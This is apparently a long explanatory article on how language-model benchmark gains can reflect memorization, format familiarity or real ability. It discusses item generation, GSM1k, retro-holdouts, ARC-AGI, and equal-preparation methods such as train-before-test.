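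SWE-bench Pro would have been a limited control for SWE-bench Verified even without its faults. Its tasks come from different projects, so it can help detect memorization of the Verified tasks. But it tests the same kind of work, so training a model to resolve GitHub issues will raise the model's score on both.

### When the control rises too

A higher score on a control benchmark is evidence of transfer only if nobody trained for that benchmark. Outsiders usually can't check this, and the best-known benchmarks are the riskiest choices. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of HumanEval and MBPP in which models did far better on the items most similar to their pretraining data than on the least similar ones. Both benchmarks have been public for years, so some of the apparent transfer between them could come from earlier exposure to both. This matters less in the Olmo experiment, because Olmo's earlier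 exposure to HumanEval was the same before and after fine-tuning. But training on MBPP might still have made it easier for the model to use solutions it had already learned.

Reinforcement learning has produced some of the better evidence for wide transfer. For the Tmax project, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI used it to train a model on command-line tasks. The model's score rose by 9.5 points on SWE-bench, which is fairly close to the trained task, and by 17.8 points on AIME, a mathematics competition. Command-line practice is unlikely to teach number theory, and a model that had learned only the form of the trained tasks should not have improved on AIME.

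The AIME gain has at least two possible explanations. The training may have taught general habits, such as checking intermediate results, that help with any long problem. Or it may have led the model to use mathematical ability it already had, as seems to have happened when Mao and colleagues raised arithmetic scores with random rewards. Repeating the command-line training with random rewards would help to separate the two. If AIME scores rose just as much, the content of the tasks would have had little to do with the gain. Under either explanation, the model would be better at mathematics in practice, whereas most of the SWE-bench models did not improve on their controls.

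DeepSWE-Preview, the only one of the seven models that improved on more controls than it got worse on, was also trained with reinforcement learning. This fits with Tmax, but only weakly. DeepSWE-Preview's largest gain on a control was 4.5 points, and it started from a different base model than the others, so the training method may not explain its gains.

These results suggest that training a model to imitate recorded solutions to one kind of task tends to produce narrow gains, and that reinforcement learning can produce broader ones. The studies differ in base model, data and amount of training as well as method, so none isolates what makes a gain transfer. They also use far smaller models than those of the leading developers, which are trained on many more kinds of task.

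Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own work based on that breadth. Developers may no longer be trying to build models that generalize far beyond their training, and may instead be training them on every common task. If they succeed, it may hardly matter that each gain is shallow. The researchers reply that developers should then say that this is their aim, and that training a model on every familiar task may not be the same as making it able to handle unfamiliar ones.

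## New questions: generated items, rebuilt test sets and ARC-AGI

A control test can mislead if it is much harder than the target test or depends on a somewhat different ability. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing new questions for the same test. A model that has memorized the old answers should score lower on the new questions, provided they are as hard as the old ones.

Questions that meet this condition are hard to write. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, review studies in which subject experts predicted how hard questions would be. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty ranged from below 0.10 to 0.80. Psychologists therefore began looking in the 1970s for ways to build questions whose difficulty they could know in advance.

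### Item models, radicals and incidentals

In automatic item generation, a program builds many questions from an item model, which is a template with fixed and variable parts. Some of the variable parts, called radicals, change how hard the question is. Others, called incidentals, are surface features that should not affect difficulty. Questions with the same radicals but different incidentals are called isomorphs and should be interchangeable.

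For example, an item model might produce the question "Sam has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many are left?" Sam and the pencils are incidentals. The number of steps is a radical, since a second gift would make the question harder. The numbers could be either, because replacing 12 with 14 hardly changes the difficulty but replacing it with 1,487 makes the question harder.

Matrix puzzles suit this method. *MatrixDeveloper*, a program described in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, treats the rules behind a puzzle as radicals and picks the colour, shape and number of symbols at random.

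The linear logistic test model (LLTM) expresses an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of its features:

bᵢ = c + Σₖ qᵢₖηₖ.

Here bᵢ is the difficulty of item i, qᵢₖ is how often feature k occurs in it, ηₖ is the difficulty that the feature adds, and c is a constant that sets the scale's zero point. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − bᵢ), as in the item response model with every discrimination equal to 1.

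*Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package* (Blum and Holling, 2018) estimated such weights from the answers of 307 people to 23 generated puzzles. Each puzzle is a two-by-two matrix with one cell missing. The other cells contain a shape with internal lines, a trapezium and a dot, and the test-taker must work out what changes from cell to cell. Reflecting the shape added 1.14 units of difficulty, removing a line 0.61, and moving the dot 0.36. The table applies these weights to someone with an ability of 1.75, with c set to zero.

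| Rules in the puzzle | Difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 1.14 | 65% |
| Reflection and line removal | 1.14 + 0.61 = 1.75 | 50% |
| Reflection, line removal and dot movement | 1.75 + 0.36 = 2.11 | 41% |
| The same three rules, with the shape starting at another angle | 2.11 | 41% |

The last two puzzles are isomorphs. The program can make up to 768 versions of one puzzle before the main problem may repeat.

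The model predicts the difficulty of real puzzles only roughly. Blum and Holling's weights explained 55% of the variation in difficulty between puzzles. *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (2022) reports that puzzle features explained about 40% in an early set of 648 puzzles, which students built by hand following a fixed procedure. Preuß and Preckel explained 83% in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* (2025), but only after dropping eight puzzles that did not fit the basic item response model, which left 18.

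Designers can also be wrong about which features make an item difficult. In an earlier study of 422 students, rotating the trapezium was among the hardest rules, with weights of 1.27 to 1.61. Blum and Holling found weights of −0.26 to 0.36 for the same rotations and had no convincing explanation for the difference. In Preuß and Preckel's puzzles, difficulty depended more on whether the figures overlapped or merged, which a designer could easily have taken for a surface feature, than on any rule.

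Whether a feature is incidental therefore has to be tested, and the result may differ between people and language models. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026) offers a way to check. It distinguishes studies in which everyone sees every surface version of an item from studies in which each person sees a different selection. The first design is tiring for people but easy with AI models, which can answer hundreds of versions without learning from them.

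The LLTM also helps to separate the possible sources of a score gain. Suppose mᵢ is the advantage that a model has on item i because it remembers that item. Then

chance of success = σ(θ + mᵢ − c − Σₖ qᵢₖηₖ).

Memorization raises mᵢ for the items that the model has seen. Training on a type of task lowers ηₖ, the difficulty of the practised features, for that model. A gain in general ability raises θ. For a fresh isomorph, mᵢ is zero and the other terms are unchanged, so it can reveal memorization but not task training. If practice cut ηₖ for reflection from 1.14 to 0.14, every new reflection puzzle would also be one unit easier. Only puzzles without reflection would show that the gain was limited to that rule.

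### How new questions change retest gains

Item generators let psychologists control how much a second test differs from the first. When people retake a test, their scores rise more on an identical form than on an alternate one, apparently because they remember answers. However, Sommer and Arendasy report that the gain is often almost as large when the alternate questions differ only in surface features.

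Remembering an answer is little use on a puzzle with different figures, so people must have learned something about how to solve puzzles with those rules. What they learned helps less on ordinary alternate forms because those forms combine rules differently. Memory of particular answers may therefore account for less of the gain on identical forms than the comparison first suggests.

In *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect* (2017), Arendasy and Sommer tested when this learning happens. They gave 960 people four ability tests twice, about a month apart. People were randomly assigned to five conditions, which varied the type of second form and whether the tests were fixed or adaptive. In an adaptive test, each question depends on how the person has performed so far. Scores rose substantially less among people whose first test was adaptive.

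Arendasy and Sommer favour the explanation that people refine their strategies while working on questions they find fairly easy, because they have attention to spare. A fixed test gives able people many such questions, while an adaptive test keeps everyone at about a 50% success rate, which leaves them less opportunity to refine their strategies. Making only the second test adaptive did not remove the gain, since people had already learned their strategies on the first.

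Studies disagree about whether this learning shows up in the item statistics. Sommer and Arendasy conclude that retesting doesn't cause differential item functioning, and that people improve in a narrow ability specific to the test. But *how to get really smart*, a study in which 189 people took two sets of generated matrix puzzles, found that item difficulties changed between sessions. An analysis within one test can't detect practice that helps equally with every item, which is another reason to compare items with different rules.

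### Rebuilding a benchmark: GSM1k

AI researchers took up the idea seriously in 2024. Their first large target was GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021 and nearly every developer reported results on. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write a replacement, GSM1k, without help from any language model.

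The writers saw three GSM8k problems at a time and had to produce new ones with the same number of steps. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers then cut the set to 1,205 problems so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

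They compared the two sets in three ways:

- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.4 from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8k.
- Two models older than GSM8k, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, had similar scores on both sets.

The result for the old models is the weakest evidence, because they could solve very few problems in either set. The test of human solvers is more useful and suggests that GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier than GSM8k.

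Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. For a model that solves about 80% of the problems, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 1.6 points. Chance could explain a drop of 2 or 3 points, but not 8. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. Even so, these models had done more than memorize answers. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

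The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or that the models may have been able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

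The second explanation implies that if a very strong model's score doesn't drop on new questions, this is weak evidence that it never saw the benchmark. A model that can solve 95% of new problems unaided can gain at most 5 points from memorizing every answer. The lack of a drop does show that memorization adds little to the score, which is what matters to someone who wants to know whether the model can do school arithmetic.

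The drop was larger for models that assigned higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test problems, which is a sign of memorization. The correlation was about 0.6. Training on similar problems could explain the rest of the variation, because it would improve a model's performance without making the exact wording of the test more probable.

### Retro-holdouts

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wanted stricter proof that old and new questions were equivalent. They wrote a replacement set for part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They call this set a retro-holdout because its questions, though written years later, could have been a withheld part of the original benchmark.

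A rebuilt test set qualified only if it passed four statistical tests. Models older than the benchmark had to do equally well on the original and rebuilt sets. The similarity in meaning between questions, measured with embeddings, had to be consistent with both sets coming from the same source. The last two tests required that neither a language model trained to tell the sets apart nor people could do so better than chance. The final set passed all four. The trained model was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and people were right 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

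Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models, and some scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. Models from leading companies also scored lower, unlike on GSM1k. GPT-3.5 dropped 13.1 points and GPT-4 dropped 11.1.

The kind of question may explain part of the difference. Arithmetic problems share a small number of methods, and a model that knows those methods can solve new problems. Each TruthfulQA question depends on a separate fact, so learning that tomato juice doesn't remove the smell of a skunk doesn't help a model answer a question about brain development. A developer who corrected a model's mistakes on the published questions would raise its score on those questions and on few others.

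The 50 GSM1k problems that were then public failed Haimes and colleagues' tests, because a trained model could tell them from GSM8k problems slightly but significantly better than chance. This matters less than it seems to, because isomorphs need to share only radicals, the features that affect difficulty, and can differ harmlessly in wording that doesn't affect it.

A difference in difficulty would distort the comparison, and the check for it is the least precise of the four. For the three old models, the gaps between TruthfulQA and its replacement were only 1 to 3 points, but their margins of error ran from 2.8 to 8 points. The replacement could be several points harder and still pass the check. That could account for a good part of a 16-point drop, but not all of it. Old models' scores are also a poor way to detect differences among hard questions. Haimes and colleagues compare the problem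 to giving a young pupil one exam in secondary school mathematics and another in university mathematics. The pupil may score the same on both even though the second is harder.

### Changed numbers and changed problems

Writing over a thousand questions by hand is expensive. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper by Apple researchers, used item models instead, turning 100 GSM8k problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on average on these versions than on the original problems, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%.

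Scores could drop when the numbers change because the model remembered the original answers, or because the new numbers are harder to calculate with. The comparison is also noisy, because a score of 85% on the 100 original problems has a standard error of 3.6 points. The irrelevant clause is a radical, since it makes the problem harder by adding the step of deciding what to ignore. Even a model with no exposure to GSM8k might therefore do worse. The large drops that follow from adding the clause show a weakness in reasoning but are little evidence of contamination.

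*MATH-Perturb*, a 2025 study by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, edited 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark in two ways. Simple edits left the original solution method intact, while hard edits kept the wording similar but made that method fail. On the hard edits, OpenAI's o1-mini lost 16.5 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9. Some of that loss must come from the new problems' greater difficulty. But models also made some of the errors by applying the old method where it did not fit, so a model can memorize a method as well as an answer.

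Newer models have sometimes passed such checks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes rewriting questions from a benchmark about reading charts. The model's scores did not fall, so remembered answers are unlikely to have produced much of the original score. But the rewritten questions are still about charts, so the result is equally compatible with a model that is good at interpreting data and one that has had a lot of practice on chart questions.

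### Distance from the training tasks

A series of new test sets, each further from the original than the last, can help separate several sources of gain, which a single new set can't do because it gives only one comparison. The table shows how much of a 20-point gain on the original items should remain at each step if the gain has only one source. This assumes that all the sets are equally difficult and depend equally on general ability.

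| Source of the gain | Original items | New numbers | New items, same format | Same skill, new format | New task family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorized methods | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill tied to the format | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill in the subject | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| General ability | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

For school arithmetic, the third column might be GSM1k, the fourth a set of receipts with errors to find, and the last a set of logic puzzles. In practice, a gain will have several sources. If a model gained 20, 17, 15, 6 and 4 points across the columns, the biggest drop, 9 points, would be between the third and fourth columns, where the format changes. That would suggest that nearly half of the original gain came from skill tied to the format, and at most 4 points from general ability.

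The GSM1k and chart comparisons stop at the third column. Results in later columns can be very different. For example, Olmo 3's gain on MuSR stories extended to the unseen half but not to the detective puzzles.

Random error is the most basic of several things that can obscure the pattern. If each set had 500 items and the models solved about 60% of them, the standard error of the difference between gains at two steps would be about 4.4 points. The 9-point loss in the example would then be just large enough to distinguish from chance, and the smaller losses would not be. Testing both models on the same items would reduce this error, as would using several related sets at each step.

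Memorizing a problem can also lower a model's score. A model that applies the memorized method to a version with a hard edit may do worse than one that has never seen the original, so the gain at that step could be negative.

The distance between a new test set and the original is hard to define. People barely notice a change from "pencils" to "shells", and it may matter little to a model, but Preuß and Preckel's overlapping figures show how unreliable such guesses can be. Researchers could instead measure distance by training a copy of an open model on the original items alone and recording how much of the gain remains on each of the other sets. If 90% of the gain remains on a set, that set is close to the original for that model, even if it looks very different to a person. Another model might order the sets differently.

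### ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning

ARC-AGI is the best-known attempt to build a test from the far end of this scale. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. At the centre of his formula is a ratio,

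generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

which he averages over many tasks. Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations differ from what the system has met before. Priors are the knowledge it started with, and experience is what it has learned from since.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 10, and both start with priors worth 10 units. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 10/20 = 0.5 for the first and 10/1,000 = 0.01 for the second. The first is therefore 50 times as efficient, although both would get the same benchmark score. By this standard, Steve Faloon's digit span is less impressive than it sounds, because he needed so much practice to reach it.

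An ARC task resembles a matrix puzzle. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The tasks are supposed to need only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object. Each task has its own rule. In item-generation terms, the hidden tasks have new combinations of radicals and are not isomorphs of the public ones.

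Chollet published 800 tasks for training and evaluation and kept others hidden. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmark, tests competition entries offline on a fully private set, so nobody outside the foundation sees the tasks. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set because they run on their developers' servers, and a developer could in principle record the questions. Zhang and colleagues faced the same risk when they sent GSM1k to commercial models.

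In the first ARC competition, in 2020, entrants together solved 49% of the private tasks with programs that searched by brute force through combinations of simple grid operations. Some of the tasks could therefore be solved without the efficient learning that Chollet had in mind, even though they were new to the programs.

### Training for the format

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI's semi-private set, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Earlier language models had done much worse. OpenAI told the ARC Prize Foundation that it had trained this version on 75% of the public training tasks. The benchmark allows that, and the hidden tasks had different rules from the public ones, so o3 can't have been recalling answers. But the training would have made it familiar with the format, and no version without that training was tested to show how much this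 helped.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same kind of grids but harder tasks. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts. The public version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 3%, compared with about 53% on the first version of the benchmark. This looks like the drop that the distance table predicts for a narrow skill, but a general ability that was good enough for the old tasks could also fall short on the harder ones.

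Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose fast, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. The foundation had already found a sign that Gemini's training included ARC material. The foundation's prompts represent each colour as a number and mention neither ARC nor colours, but an earlier version of Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in its reasoning by the colours ARC assigns to them. This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC material, which is unsurprising because the tasks have been online for years. It doesn't show that Google trained specifically for the benchmark, or how much the exposure raised the score.

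Training for the format can help. In 2024 Michael Hodel released programs that generate endless new examples of each of the 400 public training tasks, which is automatic item generation used for practice. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with a small model trained on a large number of synthetic puzzles, scoring 24% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 set. Sommer and Arendasy warn that once an item model leaks, every question it can produce is compromised. The danger is greater for AI benchmarks, because a developer can train a model directly on the output of a public generator.

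ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games. Players get no instructions and have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition than a simple pass rate would. People could complete all the games, but every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

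Those models included ones that did very well on ARC-AGI-2, so their skill with grid puzzles did not carry over to the games in any obvious way. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the games also require a model to keep track of a long series of moves, and a model that eventually wins with many wasted actions receives a low score. The launch scores are also only a baseline from March, and later models may do much better. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% to 84.6% in less than a year.

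### When nobody outside can check what is new

A hidden task is new in the sense that its exact content was not in the training data. Applying Chollet's definition also requires an estimate of how much relevant experience the model has had, which is the denominator of his efficiency ratio. If a developer has trained a model on a hundred thousand invented games, for example, another invented game is not very new to it. The training data for most leading models are secret, and an outsider who can't estimate a model's experience can't calculate its efficiency, however carefully the foundation guards its tasks.

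A developer can't have deliberately trained a model for a new kind of task if it finished the model before outsiders knew about the task. This protection is brief, and for ARC-AGI-3 it was incomplete from the start because the foundation had published sample games in 2025. Later scores become harder to interpret as developers learn what to train for. Constantly inventing new task families would help, but each one costs money and has to be tested on people to show that it is solvable.

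With open models such as Olmo 3, researchers can check better by searching the training data, but they still have to decide which training tasks count as similar. A search might easily find other grid puzzles but miss a programming exercise that taught the same rule.

Even if a developer keeps its training secret, a high score on hidden tasks shows that the model has the skill, though not how much practice it needed. If a model scores poorly despite heavy training for the format, it has learned inefficiently, unless the interface caused the low score. Outsiders can draw that conclusion only if they know about the training, so disclosing it would make low scores as informative as high ones.

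## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

Evaluators use new questions and control tests to try to find something the developer didn't train for. The opposite approach is to train every model for the benchmark until differences in their earlier preparation stop mattering. In the gain equation, this would give all the models the same intercept, so any remaining difference in scores would come from ability.

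Suppose model X would score 60 on a benchmark without any task-specific training and model Y would score 65. X's developer has given it training worth 10 points, so it scores 70 and looks like the better model. If such training can add at most 12 points to any model, and an evaluator trains both until they stop improving, X rises to 72 and Y to 77, which reverses their order. But if the evaluator stops early, after adding 1 point to X and 3 to Y, X still leads by 71 to 68. The method therefore depends on training both models until their scores plateau. People seem to reach a plateau too, since their gains from retaking a test level off after about three sessions.

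### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require the benchmark's own items to be in the data. The developers of StableLM 2, for example, rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering, and Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which trains a classifier to recognize documents similar to benchmark examples and keeps only the best-scoring 10% of the text.

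Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors don't regard task-specific training as cheating. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

To measure the effect of task-specific training, the researchers tested 56 open base models (pretrained but not fine-tuned) on MMLU and GSM8K. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers compared models released before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention this kind of training around then.

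Newer models might do better only because developers used more computing power to train them, so the researchers compared models at equal pretraining compute. They estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B is much smaller but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so their compute is nearly equal.

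They then fitted the regression

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

A is accuracy, C is compute, and r is the score from random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches c, then rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, and ε is error. The coefficient θ, which stood for latent ability in earlier sections, is here the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. With made-up values of α = 0.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, c = 22 and r = 0.25, an older model with 10²³ operations would score 45%. If θ were 0.073, a newer model with the same compute would score 52.3%.

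That was in fact the estimate of θ for MMLU, an advantage of 7.3 percentage points. For GSM8K it was 0.191, or 19.1 points.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved far more than newer ones. The estimate of θ for MMLU fell to −0.005, and newer models no longer had a statistically significant advantage on either benchmark.

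### What the disappearance of θ means

The simplest explanation is that newer models had already received much of this training, so additional training helped them less. Two experiments support this.

In one experiment, the researchers recreated the gap between older and newer models by fine-tuning some of the older models and comparing them with the same models before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned group gained an advantage similar to that of the newer models, and it disappeared when both groups received further training. In a separate check, a classifier given only a model's compute and score could tell older models from newer ones 74% of the time on GSM8K. After the older models were fine-tuned, this fell to 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

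The other experiment changed the format of the questions. In MMLU, the model sees four answers and picks a letter. In a cloze evaluation, the model never sees the list, and its answer is whichever option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, normally use cloze evaluation, and newer models had no significant advantage on them. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, newer models had a large advantage. The newer models' advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers used the cloze format.

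Memorization of particular questions can't easily explain this pattern, because the questions stayed the same. Newer models were mostly better at handling the multiple-choice format and didn't necessarily know more.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Hundreds of thousands of worked problems may have taught the older models some mathematics as well as making them familiar with the task. In that case, the newer models really were better at mathematics at release, and the older ones caught up by learning it. The disappearance of θ would then mean that the advantage was real but easy to acquire.

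A result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a moderate effect. In a related regression, the newer models' remaining advantage on GSM8K was 0.000 with a standard error of 0.032, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points in either direction, compared with about 2 for MMLU. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since 8 of the 20 models dated after November 2023 are versions of Qwen. The researchers allowed for this by grouping models by family when they calculated the standard errors.

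The gap did not close on some benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks without adapting the training data to them. The newer models' advantage practically vanished on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR. It shrank by only 19% on MMLU Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and remained significant on both.

MMLU Pro questions have ten possible answers, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong answers from each question, the remaining advantage fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. This suggests that better-matched training would close more of the gap. But the same explanation could be given for any remaining gap, including one that reflects a real improvement in ability. To guard against that, researchers would need to set a stopping rule in advance,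 such as training until scores on a validation set level off.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models score no better than chance, but accuracy rises sharply once models pass a certain size. Researchers call this emergence, and it is worrying because it suggests that they can't predict what larger models will do from tests on small ones. On MMLU, the rise began at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, it began at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before this training and 95% after it.

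MMLU scores rose sharply even under the Brier score, which takes into account the probability a model gives to each answer. This is evidence against other researchers' explanation that emergence comes from scoring rules that give no credit for being nearly right. The rise was much smoother with cloze questions, so it seems many small models had some of the knowledge but couldn't yet use it to choose a letter.

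Fine-tuning lowered the threshold but didn't remove it, since the smallest models still scored at about chance. The result covers only two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, so other abilities might still appear abruptly. Where suitable training data exist, though, fine-tuning small models first should help developers better predict how larger ones will perform.

### Rankings after equal training

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied equal preparation on a larger scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, chose the best version using separate validation questions, and then tested it. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

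They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would rank the models in the same order. Their measure was Kendall's τ. For every pair of models, two benchmarks either agree or disagree about which is better, and

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

If one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs of models and disagree on one, so τ is 1/3. Averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, τ was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after training. This means that two benchmarks put, on average, 76% of model pairs in the same order before training and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

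Some of this improvement doesn't require fine-tuning. When the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt, τ rose to 0.61 without any change to the models.

They also used principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. This component accounted for 70% of the variation before training and 86% after. For Qwen models alone, it rose from 74% to 93%. The one-factor model would predict this rise if unequal preparation had been adding differences unrelated to general ability. The result also bears on whether a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can summarize many benchmarks.

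Fine-tuning might have made the rankings agree artificially, for example by favoring models that are easy to fine-tune. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the original models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent for any of them to have seen. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78, so fine-tuning seems to have revealed a difference that was already there. The agreement was weaker, at 0.51, for models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

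However, differences in model size explain much of the agreement. The largest models had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Similarly, almost any two tests would rank a group of five-year-olds and adults in much the same order. The table shows the average τ among models of similar size.

| Parameters (billions) | As released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
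| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal training helped in every group, but often not by much. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still ranked a typical pair of models in the same order only 64% of the time. People usually choose between models of similar size and cost, and the rankings are least reliable for those comparisons. Random error also matters more there because the scores are closer together.

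### What a model can do and what it could learn to do

A normal test measures a model's performance as released. Zhang and colleagues say that their method, which gives every model the same preparation first, measures a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after training for the task. They recommend using it alongside normal testing.

Whether a model's potential or its current performance matters more depends on the decision. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents should care about potential. A hospital that will use the model unchanged needs to know how it performs now, even if that performance comes entirely from training on similar cases. For dangerous abilities, potential may matter more, because someone else could fine-tune the model.

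A model's scores before and after training can differ widely. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested models on diagnosing patients from their medical records. Gemma-3-1B was right 21.9% of the time before training, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3% afterwards. MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models reached roughly the accuracy of human doctors. The low scores before training partly reflected unfamiliarity with the task, but a doctor using the released version would still have received the worse diagnoses.

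Potential also depends on the training. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its scores on MATH-500 differed by more than 16 points. An evaluator who used only one of those datasets could mistake the dataset's effect for a property of the model. The same training can also suit some models better than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors found that their standard settings lowered the accuracy of several models, including Llama 3 8B, so they trained those models more gently. When they searched for the best settings for newer models only, θ for MMLU changed only from −0.005 to 0.005, so the choice of settings doesn't explain their main result.

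### Reasoning models, agents and closed weights

Wang and Heckel developed their method for cases where no suitable training set exists. It has two stages of reinforcement learning. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times and is rewarded for giving the most common answer, so this stage doesn't use the benchmark's correct answers. Changing the starting question altered the MATH-500 score by less than 1 point.

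The first stage can be essential. Without it, one model learned to give appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93% of its responses, because training rewarded self-consistent responses whether or not the diagnosis was right.

The researchers used this method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions that other groups had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In the published results, the further training had raised scores by an average of 27 points. After every model received the same preparation, the difference almost disappeared. The method supplies so little new information that it's unlikely to have taught the base model much mathematics. A gain from it is therefore better evidence of an existing ability than a gain from fine-tuning on 600,000 problems.

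But the gap may not have been this small. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized many MATH-500 problems, so the preparation may have helped it retrieve answers. In a comparison using Llama, where memorization is less of a concern, the gap still shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. However, the published scores came from other groups' tests, which may have used different settings. The trained Llama model's score even fell, from 50.0% to 46.3%. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which could hold back models that have learned to reason at length.

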